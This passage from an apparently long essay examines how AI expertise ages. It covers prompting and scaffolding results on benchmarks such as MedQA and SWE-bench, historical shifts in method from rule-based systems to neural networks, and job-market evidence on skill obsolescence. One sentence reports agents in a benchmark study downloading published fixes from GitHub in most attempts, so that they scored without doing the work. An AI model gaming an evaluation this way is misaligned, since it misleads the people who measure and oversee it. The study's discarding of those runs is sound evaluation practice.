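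Medprompt also remained useful for people on smaller budgets. On all the MedQA questions, GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt reached 88% accuracy for about $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and an ensemble of o1-preview runs reached 96% for about $500.

### Step-by-step prompts on newer models

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason step by step, on difficult science questions. The prompts generally improved non-reasoning models a little. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took longer to answer.

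*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three small models from 2024, using about 1,300 school mathematics problems and averaging ten runs. Mathstral had special training in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 had some, and Llama 3.1 had none.

| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples |
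|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The human-written worked examples helped Llama a great deal but lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest the examples distracted the specialized models by making them copy an unfamiliar style. They compare such prompts to the hand-designed features of early machine learning. The examples were chosen at random, but *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several careful ways of choosing examples and also found that strong models rarely did better with them than with the problem alone.

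Prompting techniques age at different speeds. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 programming tasks. Adding solved examples to the prompt increased the number of tasks GPT-3.5 completed by about 10%, but increased the number for GPT-4o by only about 3%. Examples hurt the older of two Qwen versions and helped the newer one. These differences amount to a handful of tasks, and all six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the study is better evidence against a universal rule than for any particular trend.

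Some prompting skills became product features. Nori and colleagues found that telling o1-preview to spend longer reasoning made it more accurate. Two years later, according to *Exstill*, OpenAI's users could choose the amount of reasoning from a menu, and Google offered a similar control.

### Specialized models overtaken by general ones

Training a model on a specialist subject was another way to improve its answers. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters and training text that was about half financial. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on most of the financial tests where they could compare the two.

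In medicine, too, early models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT needed specialized training text because they were small, according to Nori and colleagues. Larger general models then outperformed them. Even Med-Gemini, a Google model with extra medical training and access to web search, scored 91.1% on MedQA, about five points below the general-purpose o1-preview.

Specialized training still has some value. *Exstill* cites research showing that models trained to reason on general tasks do less well on financial problems, and developers have now built reasoning models for finance. A company may also have records that no general model was trained on. The people who prepared BloombergGPT's data probably kept more useful knowledge than the model's early obsolescence suggests, because they could also use well-prepared data to train a later model.

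### A coding agent in a hundred lines

Scaffolding seemed a safer specialty than prompting, because even a good model needs some way to act. The usual test for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, which SWE-bench describes as 500 real programming problems that people confirmed were solvable. An agent receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and passes if its changes satisfy the project's tests.

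The choice of scaffold made a large difference in 2024. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of problems with a scaffold called SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, which leads the model through fixed steps. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores with three scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The survey treats these two Claude models as one, so part of that range may come from differences between the models rather than the scaffolds.

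SWE-agent's developers then tried working without most of the scaffolding. Their *mini-swe-agent* has a core of about 100 lines of code and one tool, the bash command line. It solved 74% of the problems with Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluation group METR also found little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that these two commercial coding tools did not outperform METR's own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

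Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in the scaffolds Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated identical runs, because an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome for a median of 13% of problems, the same as rerunning an unchanged scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

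Earlier studies had found gaps of more than 20 points between scaffolds, but mostly from single runs. In one study, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so part of that study's gap between scaffolds came from how well the researchers had connected this one.

Costs vary more between scaffolds than success rates do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 harder tasks and attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold. But one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found a 40-fold difference in token use between scaffolds whose success rates were within eight points of each other, though the scaffolds may not all count tokens in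 the same way.

### Will better models absorb the scaffold?

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, predicted in June 2025 that the scaffolds people were building around reasoning models would become unnecessary. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he called scaffolds "a crutch" and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". He pointed out that engineers had built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models removed the need for these systems and often did better without them.

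Brown works for a company that sells models, but some scaffold builders have had similar experiences. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added code that periodically cleared the context. Anthropic cites the assumption behind this code as one that no longer held with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5.

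Among working scaffolds, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of scaffold. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with one model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points in one scaffold. The engineer Addy Osmani takes the opposite view in *Agent Harness Engineering*. He argues from his own experience that a decent model with a great scaffold beats a great model with a bad one, which may be true if the bad scaffold is bad enough.

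Scaffolds have several parts, and better models may not make all of them unnecessary. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold whose parts they could remove one at a time. The planning part made the model keep a written list of steps. The tools part provided separate commands for reading, searching and editing files, and without it the model had only bash. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

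| Model | Full scaffold | Without planning | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion parameters | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The Nemotron results fit Brown's prediction closely. The smallest model depended on planning and special tools, while the largest did better with only bash, at about half the cost. But Mistral's model, which was as strong as the largest Nemotron with the full scaffold, lost 23 points without the tools. So a builder can't use a model's overall strength to predict which tools it needs.

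The benefit of context management, which means deciding what to shorten or drop from a long conversation, depended mainly on the size of the model's context window. With a 32,000-token window, it raised success by an average of 35.7 points, because most runs without it overflowed and stopped. With a 128,000-token window, the gain was 2.7 points. A larger window removes much of the need for this skill, though longer tasks could bring it back.

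Brown advised developers to keep building scaffolds that improved their products, but not to spend six months on something that a better model might replace in that time. He thought collecting data to train models for a particular use was safer, because the same data could improve later models.

### Which prompting and scaffolding skills lasted

Most of the skills that lost their value made up for things models did badly, such as showing their working, combining several attempts to imitate reasoning, or continuing to work near the end of the context window. Each skill was useful until training fixed the weakness, and nobody outside the labs could be sure when that would happen.

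Stating a task clearly is different because it gives the model information it doesn't have. The question about masks leaves out whether the clinic opens at weekends and has to keep a reserve. A better model might prompt the user for these details, but somebody still has to know them. The measured benefit can be small when a task is already clear. Nori and colleagues found that describing the task in more detail helped o1-preview only slightly on multiple-choice exams, where there is little to misunderstand.

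Checking output has also kept its value. In the study by Pushkin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one worked example when a program looked for the answer in a fixed format. It scored 86.9% when the researchers asked it to state its final answer separately. Anyone who relied on the first score would have concluded that the model could hardly do arithmetic.

Stronger agents can make checking harder because they have more ways to get a good score without doing the work. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

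## Whether established researchers changed their minds or were replaced

When a new method wins, researchers who know the old one can change their minds and learn the new one (conversion), leave the field (exit), or carry on as before while newcomers outnumber them (dilution). Most papers end up using the new method in all three cases, so paper counts don't show which one occurred. The difference matters for judging experts because a field can adopt a new method through dilution without any of its established researchers changing their minds.

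### Planck's principle

The saying that science advances one funeral at a time is the usual short version of a claim by the physicist Max Planck, who thought scientists rarely changed their minds. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age affected how readily British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But among those who had accepted it by then, age made no difference to how soon they did so.

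In geology, older scientists were quicker to accept that continents move. Peter Messeri (1988) studied the views of 96 North American earth scientists during the 1960s and early 1970s, when the idea went from widely rejected to widely accepted. Those who adopted it by 1963 had been in the profession about 19 years longer, on average, than those who had not. Younger scientists caught up only after 1966, when strong new evidence had made it safer to agree. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that senior scientists had better job security, which made it less risky for them to hold an unorthodox view.

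*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for Planck's view. The researchers identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used keywords and wording to identify the small fields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The extra papers came mainly from people entering from other fields, not from rivals within it, and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

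Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the star scientists used their control of funding or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, so a field can be slow to change even if that person is not ignoring evidence. Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary research within a settled framework, and they warn against applying their results to other sciences. They also note that tests have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a paradigm shift.

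### Separating converts from newcomers

Sobchuk and Beheim borrowed a method from evolutionary ecology that divides a change in a group's average into the effects of people arriving, people leaving and individuals changing. Applied to a research field, it looks like this:

*R* × Δ*p* = *i*(*p*ₙ − *p*) − *e*(*p*ₗ − *p*) + *rd*

Here *p* is the initial share of researchers who use the new method, and Δ*p* is the change in that share. The shares among newcomers and leavers are *p*ₙ and *p*ₗ, and *d* is the change in the share among stayers. The numbers of newcomers, leavers and stayers, each divided by the field's original size, are *i*, *e* and *r*. *R* is the field's new size divided by its original size.

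Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 10 of whom use neural networks. Over the next few years, 20 people leave, none of them network users. Of the 80 who stay, 16 switch to networks. Another 120 people arrive, and 90 of them use networks. The field now has 200 researchers, and 116 of them, or 58%, use networks:

2 × 0.48 = 1.2 × (0.75 − 0.10) − 0.2 × (0 − 0.10) + 0.8 × 0.20

Newcomers account for 39 of the 48 percentage points that networks gained, researchers who switched for 8, and departures for 1. If nobody had switched, networks would still have reached 50%.

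Sobchuk and Beheim applied their method to the topics of about 23,000 works of English-language fiction published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors changed the topics more than individual authors changing their interests did, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. The proportions may be quite different in AI because researchers, unlike novelists, compete on benchmarks. But computational linguistics has grown so fast that newcomers could have changed the field's mix of topics a lot even if established researchers kept working on the same ones.

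### Arrivals and departures in computational linguistics

Anderson and colleagues found that retention in the field, the overlap between the authors active in successive three-year periods, jumped between 1989 and 1994, when US government evaluations drew people in. It dropped when the evaluations ended but settled at a higher level than before the jump, and from 2002 it rose steadily. If statistics had driven linguists out, one might expect retention to have fallen as statistical methods spread.

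This is only weak evidence that linguists stayed. The published curve covers authors with at least ten papers in the archive, though the trend was similar without that threshold. Retention also depends on growth. If 100 authors all stay and 100 newcomers join them, retention is 100/200, or 50%, even though nobody has left. And a grammar writer who stayed counts as retained whether or not they switched to statistics.

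The 25 prolific speech researchers were all newcomers from a field that already used statistics. The departure of 16 of them after the evaluations is therefore not evidence either way about whether linguists who had been writing grammars since 1980 were pushed out.

Some researchers who took part in the evaluations appear to have changed their minds. To attend the Message Understanding Conferences, researchers had to enter a system that filled in templates about events described in texts. According to Anderson and colleagues, authors who had worked on this task later moved to finding names in text, using learning programs trained on examples that linguists had marked.

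Kenneth Church is a clearer example of a researcher who changed his mind. His 1983 doctoral thesis at MIT used phrase-structure grammar to analyse the sounds of speech. By 1988 he was at AT&T, labelling parts of speech with probabilities estimated from text. Church gives practical reasons for the rebellion he helped lead: the field was stuck on very hard problems, far more text had become available, and he and his allies thought it better to do something simple than nothing. In 1993 they started a small workshop on large text collections, which grew into the EMNLP conference. Because Church had learned the older approach before rejecting it, he could still explain its supporters' arguments in 2011.

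### The perceptron dispute

Resistance to neural networks lasted much longer. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what this kind of classifier can do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

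The standard example of a pattern it cannot learn is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to meet all of these conditions:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

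A second layer removes the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit turns on only when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that layers could be combined, but nobody then had a good general way to train such networks, and they guessed that adding layers would lead nowhere. That guess was wrong, though their proof is still correct. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which works backwards from the errors in the output to adjust the weights in every layer.

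The proof alone can't explain why most AI researchers gave up on networks, because Church found that popular methods such as naive Bayes and logistic regression have the same limit. In a 1996 history of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that researchers could interpret the proofs in more than one way. In his account, the view that the proofs had discredited neural networks prevailed because symbolic AI, the approach based on rules and logic, was becoming established and its proponents controlled the field's funding and authority. People rewrote the history after networks revived in the 1980s.

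Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières (2018) used citations to trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI was dominant from about the mid-1960s until the 1990s, after which the balance shifted towards neural networks. Their citation curves show which approach had more influence, but researchers who switched approaches and newcomers affect the curves in much the same way, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

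Planck's principle, that new ideas win as their opponents die, fits the dispute over neural networks badly. Rosenblatt, who championed them, died in 1971, while they were losing. Their critics Minsky and Papert both lived until 2016, by which time neural networks had won.

### Rejected papers and the reasons for them

Backpropagation made neural networks popular again, and in the 1990s banks used Yann LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques. But by the 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

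In a 2019 lecture, Hinton listed some of the rejections that followed. In 2007, he said, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, turned down a paper on deep learning by his group because they had already accepted one on the subject. In 2009 a reviewer told Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the method, that papers on neural networks did not belong at ICML, the other leading conference. Hinton was recalling opponents who had since been proved wrong, so his account may not be fair to the reviewers.

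In 2012 LeCun wrote to an organizer of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper about labelling every part of a scene. He said that his group's system beat all published results on three standard datasets and was about ten times faster than its rivals. He was astonished that the reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against it. He said he would stop submitting to vision conferences until more of their reviewers took an interest in learned features. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest later that year.

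For much of this period, the doubters had good reasons. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) reports that researchers widely regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance. Training a support vector machine finds the best solution to a well-defined mathematical problem, whereas a network may settle on a poor one, depending on its starting weights. Large networks also needed more labelled data than most researchers had before ImageNet. Someone choosing a method in 2005 would usually have been right to avoid deep networks, but it was much riskier to conclude that they would still perform worse with a hundred times as much data and computing power.

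These reasons don't excuse the response to LeCun's paper, because he already had the results. His reviewers seem to have cared more about what a vision paper could teach them than about its results, and researchers can learn little about designing features from a network that learns its own. Wanting to learn from a paper is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to which systems will work best. Reviewers also see many unfashionable ideas that deserve to fail, and people remember LeCun's letter because his idea succeeded.

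In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded their own conference, ICLR, much as Church and his allies had started a workshop twenty years earlier. Within a few years ICLR was one of the three most influential conferences in machine learning. Bao and colleagues found that the topics of papers at the older conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, became steadily more like those at ICLR.

### Who changed after AlexNet

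Bao and colleagues also followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each person's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones. After 2012, about 60% of the yearly scores fell between 25 and 50. Most of the researchers who kept publishing at these conferences had therefore moved away from their earlier work without abandoning it.

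Prolific researchers changed least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a score about 3 points higher, indicating less change, and people in long-standing teams also changed less. Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, but this is mainly true when success is measured by number of papers. Moving from the middle to the top of the previous year's citation ranking was associated with a rise of less than one point.

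A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher resisted change. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 1990 would score high by continuing to do so, and someone who applied neural networks to an old problem would be counted as having moved.

After 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Declining interest in the researchers' topics explained only about a fifth of the difference in rank. However, when Bao and colleagues compared matched pairs of similar researchers over the whole period, the difference in citations was only about one point and could have been due to chance.

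The timing of the penalty may matter more than its size. The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew until 2022. A productive researcher who judged the new method by its effect on their own career would have seen little reason to switch in those first three years, even though the ImageNet results were already public.

The number of researchers from this group who appeared in the data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then gradually recovered. Much of the fall comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the group, which includes everyone who published in 2012, even those who never did so again, and nobody whose first paper came in 2013. Established researchers were more likely to stay. Those who stopped appearing were mostly junior people with few papers and few citations, and some may have published elsewhere. How closely researchers had stuck to their earlier work did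 not predict whether they left.

Bao and colleagues compared each researcher with the same person in other years, so their main results can't show whether older people took up deep learning later than younger ones. Evidence from the natural sciences suggests that they may have. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that the established scientists on papers that use AI are on average about 11% younger than those on other papers. Habits may matter too. According to *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), scientists who keep exploring new fields remain innovative throughout their careers, while those who stay specialized become less innovative over time.

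Many established researchers who switched methods probably depended on newcomers. The researchers whom Bao and colleagues followed published with a growing share of new collaborators after 2013. In biomedicine, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* reports that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author are the most likely to use new ideas. R-CNN, the system that brought learned features to object detection, came from a team of this kind. The paper's first author, Ross Girshick, had finished his doctorate the year before. Its last author, Jitendra Malik, was a senior vision researcher who had wanted to see neural networks succeed on PASCAL VOC before being convinced.

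## How fast each kind of knowledge lost its value

Changes of method in AI have taken from one year to nearly thirty, depending on the case and on where the count begins. The periods below run from a new method's first decisive result to its use by most of the field, or the closest date on record.

| Case | First decisive result | Majority use | Years | Mostly lost | Mostly lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
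| Speech recognition | Dragon, 1974 | Sphinx, 1987 | 13 | Separate rule modules, formulas for combining their scores | Beam search, lists of speech sounds |
| Computational linguistics | IBM's Coling paper, 1988 | Nearly all ACL papers, about 2000 | 12 | Hand-written grammars and translation rules | Marking up text, knowledge of hard cases |
| Expert systems | None | None | – | Large rule bases, Lisp machine hardware | Drawing knowledge out of specialists |
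| Game programs (chess) | AlphaZero, 2017 | Stockfish, 2020 | 3 | Hand-written evaluation | Alpha-beta search, large-scale testing |
| Computer vision | AlexNet, 2012 | Most ImageNet teams, 2013 | 1 | Hand-designed features | Camera geometry, training on altered images |
| Language processing | BERT, 2018 | Most model names in EMNLP papers, by 2020 | 2 | Taggers, parsers and feature templates | Judging output, preparing data |
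| Prompting | o1-preview, 2024 | Unknown | – | Worked examples, step-by-step prompts | Stating the task, checking output |

These end dates rest on different kinds of evidence. Only the computational linguistics date comes from counting a whole field's papers. The speech date is the year Carnegie Mellon, once the centre of the rule-based approach, built a leading statistical system. The chess date covers a single program, though the strongest one, and the vision date covers 24 teams in a contest. Expert systems have no dates because no rival method beat them. Prompting has no end date because most prompts are private, so nobody can count how many builders dropped their worked examples.

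### Counting from an earlier start

Nearly all ACL papers were statistical by about 2000. The shift to statistical methods therefore took about 28 years counting from the start of IBM's speech research in 1972, or 12 counting from the 1988 Coling paper. Because that paper included no translations, a strict reader might count from Candide's first government test in 1992, which gives about eight years.

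Other shifts also look longer when measured from early efforts. Researchers popularized backpropagation in 1986, 27 years before most ImageNet teams were using deep networks. NeuroChess learned its evaluation function in 1995, 25 years before Stockfish added a learned one. By this measure, the shifts in language, vision and chess took about equally long.

People had less warning than the early dates suggest. NeuroChess won few of its games, and a chess programmer in 1995 had no good way to tell it from the many ideas that failed. The later dates are a better guide to how long an expert has once a rival method has clearly won.

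### Are shifts getting faster?

Going by the later dates, shifts have sped up. The older ones took 12 or 13 years, and the recent ones took between one and three. The mismatched end dates probably don't explain all of this difference. Carnegie Mellon took 13 years to get from Dragon to Sphinx, while members of Oxford's vision team went from Fisher vectors to a convolutional network in two. But only five of the shifts have dates, and the three recent ones show no trend. A single drop in duration sometime between 2000 and 2012 would fit the evidence as well as steady acceleration.

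Any list drawn up in 2026 will also make recent shifts look quick. A shift that began in 2018 and takes 12 years won't finish until 2030, so it can't be on the list yet, while one that took two years can. Recent shifts also have better records, such as the contest results and dated code that show when AlexNet won or Stockfish switched to neural-network evaluation. Older shifts have vaguer records, so historians can trace them back to almost any early hint of the idea, which makes them look longer.

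How often methods seem to change also depends on how big a change has to be to count. Church and Liberman divide the history of computational linguistics into phases starting in the 1950s, 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, so by their count a major change has come every twenty years, with no acceleration. Interviewees in the study by Gururaja and colleagues counted smaller changes, such as the move to prompting, so they saw one every few years.

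If shifts have become faster, shared benchmarks are a likely reason. Church and Liberman report colleagues' suggestion that researchers were slow to appreciate deep networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was any good. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that people spent about 20 years improving part-of-speech tagging, whereas researchers now "solve" most benchmarks within a few years or even months. But benchmarks can also hold a method back. Some interviewees complained that neural networks were neglected until 2011 because funders wanted ideas that scored well immediately.

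Open code makes it easier to switch methods. Interviewees described students getting state-of-the-art results within an hour of starting on a problem. But work that the existing code doesn't support becomes harder by comparison, which could slow a future shift that needs different software.

Growth in the field also speeds the spread of a new method. The number of authors in the ACL archive rose by an average of 8% a year between 1980 and 2022. At that rate, newcomers match the original researchers in number after nine years, even if nobody leaves. At 25% a year, it takes about three years. If all the newcomers learn the new method, it can reach half the field in that time even if none of the original researchers learn it.

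### Changes that destroy skills and changes that build on them

Another possible explanation comes from management research. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technical changes into those that enhance existing firms' competence and those that destroy it. They expected more new firms to enter an industry after a competence-destroying change, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. Data on airlines, cement and minicomputers supported this, although airlines had not gone through a competence-destroying change.

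In a later paper, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), Anderson and Tushman predicted that the unsettled period after a change would last longer if the change destroyed competence. They followed cement makers from 1888 to 1980, along with glass and minicomputer makers, and found that the length of this period did depend on how the change affected existing skills.

Differences in how much researchers had to learn could account for much of the apparent speed-up in AI. The statistical turn required grammar writers to learn probability. Vision researchers in 2012 had less to learn because they already trained classifiers and tested them on new images. The explanation fits, but it is easy to say a change destroyed expertise once we know how long the change took.

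Who does well after a change in methods may depend on access to the new skills as well as on how much old skill the change destroys. Sosa (2011) argued this in *From old competence destruction to new competence access*, which compared two such changes in the search for cancer drugs. Vision researchers had unusually good access because AlexNet's code was published and the hardware was cheap.

### Parts and how they fit together

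In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguished what engineers know about a product's parts from what they know about how the parts work together. They studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer to make chips. They gathered costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technologies stayed largely the same, but the way the parts interacted changed four times, and each time a newcomer took the lead.

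In 1973 Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. That year it introduced a model that could also hold the two slightly apart to avoid damage. The mechanism that set the gap now had to keep the mask exactly parallel to the wafer, and its accuracy depended on how it connected to the rest of the machine. Kasper changed it only slightly. When customers complained of inaccuracy, the company blamed wafer-processing errors, because those had been the usual cause with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better machine and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981, though it also had manufacturing problems and several changes of management.

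Henderson and Clark's distinction between knowledge of parts and knowledge of how they connect helps explain why some shifts in AI devalued builders' expertise more than others. Stockfish's developers replaced one part, the evaluation function, so knowledge of search kept its value. Speech builders did much the same when they replaced the bell curves with a neural network. BERT and end-to-end speech networks instead removed the separate stages, so builders' knowledge of the connections lost its value, even if they still understood each task. For example, they no longer needed to know how a tagger's mistakes cause errors in a parser.

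### Does knowledge of the problem last longest?

In most of the cases, knowledge of the problem outlasted knowledge of a particular system. Knowing that a speech sound changes with its neighbours remained useful long after Hearsay-II. Professional translators could still rank translations correctly after the systems of 2012 had gone out of use. Girshick's understanding of false alarms in object detection carried over from part models to R-CNN. For someone who builds prompts, knowing what a clinic needs will stay useful longer than knowing a phrase that made GPT-3 write out its reasoning.

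XCON is an exception, because its facts about Digital's computers went out of date while the method stayed the same. Knowledge of a problem can also lose its value when people stop working on it. Work on parsing almost disappeared from EMNLP papers between 2020 and 2025, though English grammar hardly changed.

In chess, knowledge of a method outlasted knowledge of the game, the reverse of the expected order. Stockfish's developers deleted decades of work on judging positions but kept alpha-beta search. Speech recognizers also still use beam search. But other knowledge of methods, such as how best to tune AlphaGo, lost its value within two years. Search may have lasted because a program with a learned evaluation still gains from looking ahead.

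General research skill, such as knowing how many tests a result needs, held up everywhere. But this conclusion may be circular, because anyone who sorts knowledge after a shift will be tempted to call whatever survived general and the rest specific. A fairer test would sort people's skills before a shift and check on them afterward.

### Evidence from job advertisements and pay

The economists Deming and Noray (2020) came closer to such a test in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* by applying one rule to every skill that employers mentioned. They used 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which named about 15,000 skills. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and was no more than a fifth as common in 2019. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed an old skill, such as Adobe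 Flash. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for these jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with 29% for all occupations.

For each occupation, Deming and Noray also added up the size of the change in the share of job advertisements asking for each skill. If Python went from 10% of advertisements to 40% and Flash went from 15% to none, those two skills would add 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 to the occupation's score. Computing occupations scored 4.8, schoolteachers scored 1.6 and the average was 3.0. About a third of the turnover in skills came from specific software, so these measures probably capture knowledge of particular tools better than knowledge of problems.

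Their model of earnings is a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker starts with skill *H* and learns an amount *a* each year, while a share Δ of the job's tasks is new each year. Earnings in year *t* are then proportional to:

(*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1)

With *H* at 100 and *a* at 10, a worker whose job changes by 2% a year reaches 163 in year 11. If the job changes by 5% a year, the same worker reaches only 120.

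Pay roughly follows this pattern. In US survey data from 2009 to 2017, computer science and engineering graduates' pay rose with age, but their lead over a comparison group from other subjects shrank from about 45% early in their careers to 33% by age 50. At 26, 59% of them worked in computing or engineering, compared with 41% at 50, mostly because others had gone into management. The survey didn't follow the same people over time, so the older and younger graduates may have differed in other ways besides the age of their skills.

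Deming and Noray also used newspaper job advertisements from earlier decades to check whether skill change had sped up. The rate of skill change in scientific and technical jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, rose again in the late 1980s, and fell in the 1990s. One fast decade in AI would therefore be weak evidence that skills will keep expiring faster.

The market for Flash shows more directly how much expertise carries over to other work. Job openings fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, and Horton and Tambe found that experience with Flash did not fully transfer to other technical work. Flash specialists' average wage held steady, but older specialists' hourly pay and hours both fell, while younger ones earned slightly more.

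More recent figures are mostly about people who use AI. PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) reports that skills are changing more than twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer Methodology* (2026) defines exposure by how relevant AI is to the work, so the figure is a poor measure of how quickly the skills of people who build AI lose value.

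### Failed shifts and skills that quietly lasted

The seven cases are well known because some established expertise lost its value. Expected shifts that never happened attract less attention. Two examples are Japan's national computing project and the return to theory that Church thought possible. Someone who had retrained for either would have been worse off than a colleague who ignored it. Without a proper list of such failures, nobody can work out how often a promising new method makes old skills useless.

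Henderson and Clark's study has a similar bias. They picked their industry partly because it had several examples of the kind of change they wanted to study.

Skills that stay useful are just as easy to overlook. Deming and Noray's job advertisements partly correct for this, because they cover ordinary jobs whether or not anything dramatic happened to them. In 2007, 84% of computing and mathematical advertisements did not ask for a skill that later collapsed, even though computing jobs changed faster than any others. That figure somewhat overstates how well skills lasted, because a skill that became half as common would not count as having collapsed.

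Some skills also regain their value. Church and Liberman give the example of Gerard Salton, who kept working on ways to represent texts as vectors when this was out of fashion. A historian writing then might well have counted his expertise as lost.

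## Whether Sutton's bitter lesson explains the cases

People in AI often cite Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* to explain why one kind of expertise after another lost its value. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published it in March 2019 and drew his examples from chess, Go, speech, language and vision.

### The argument

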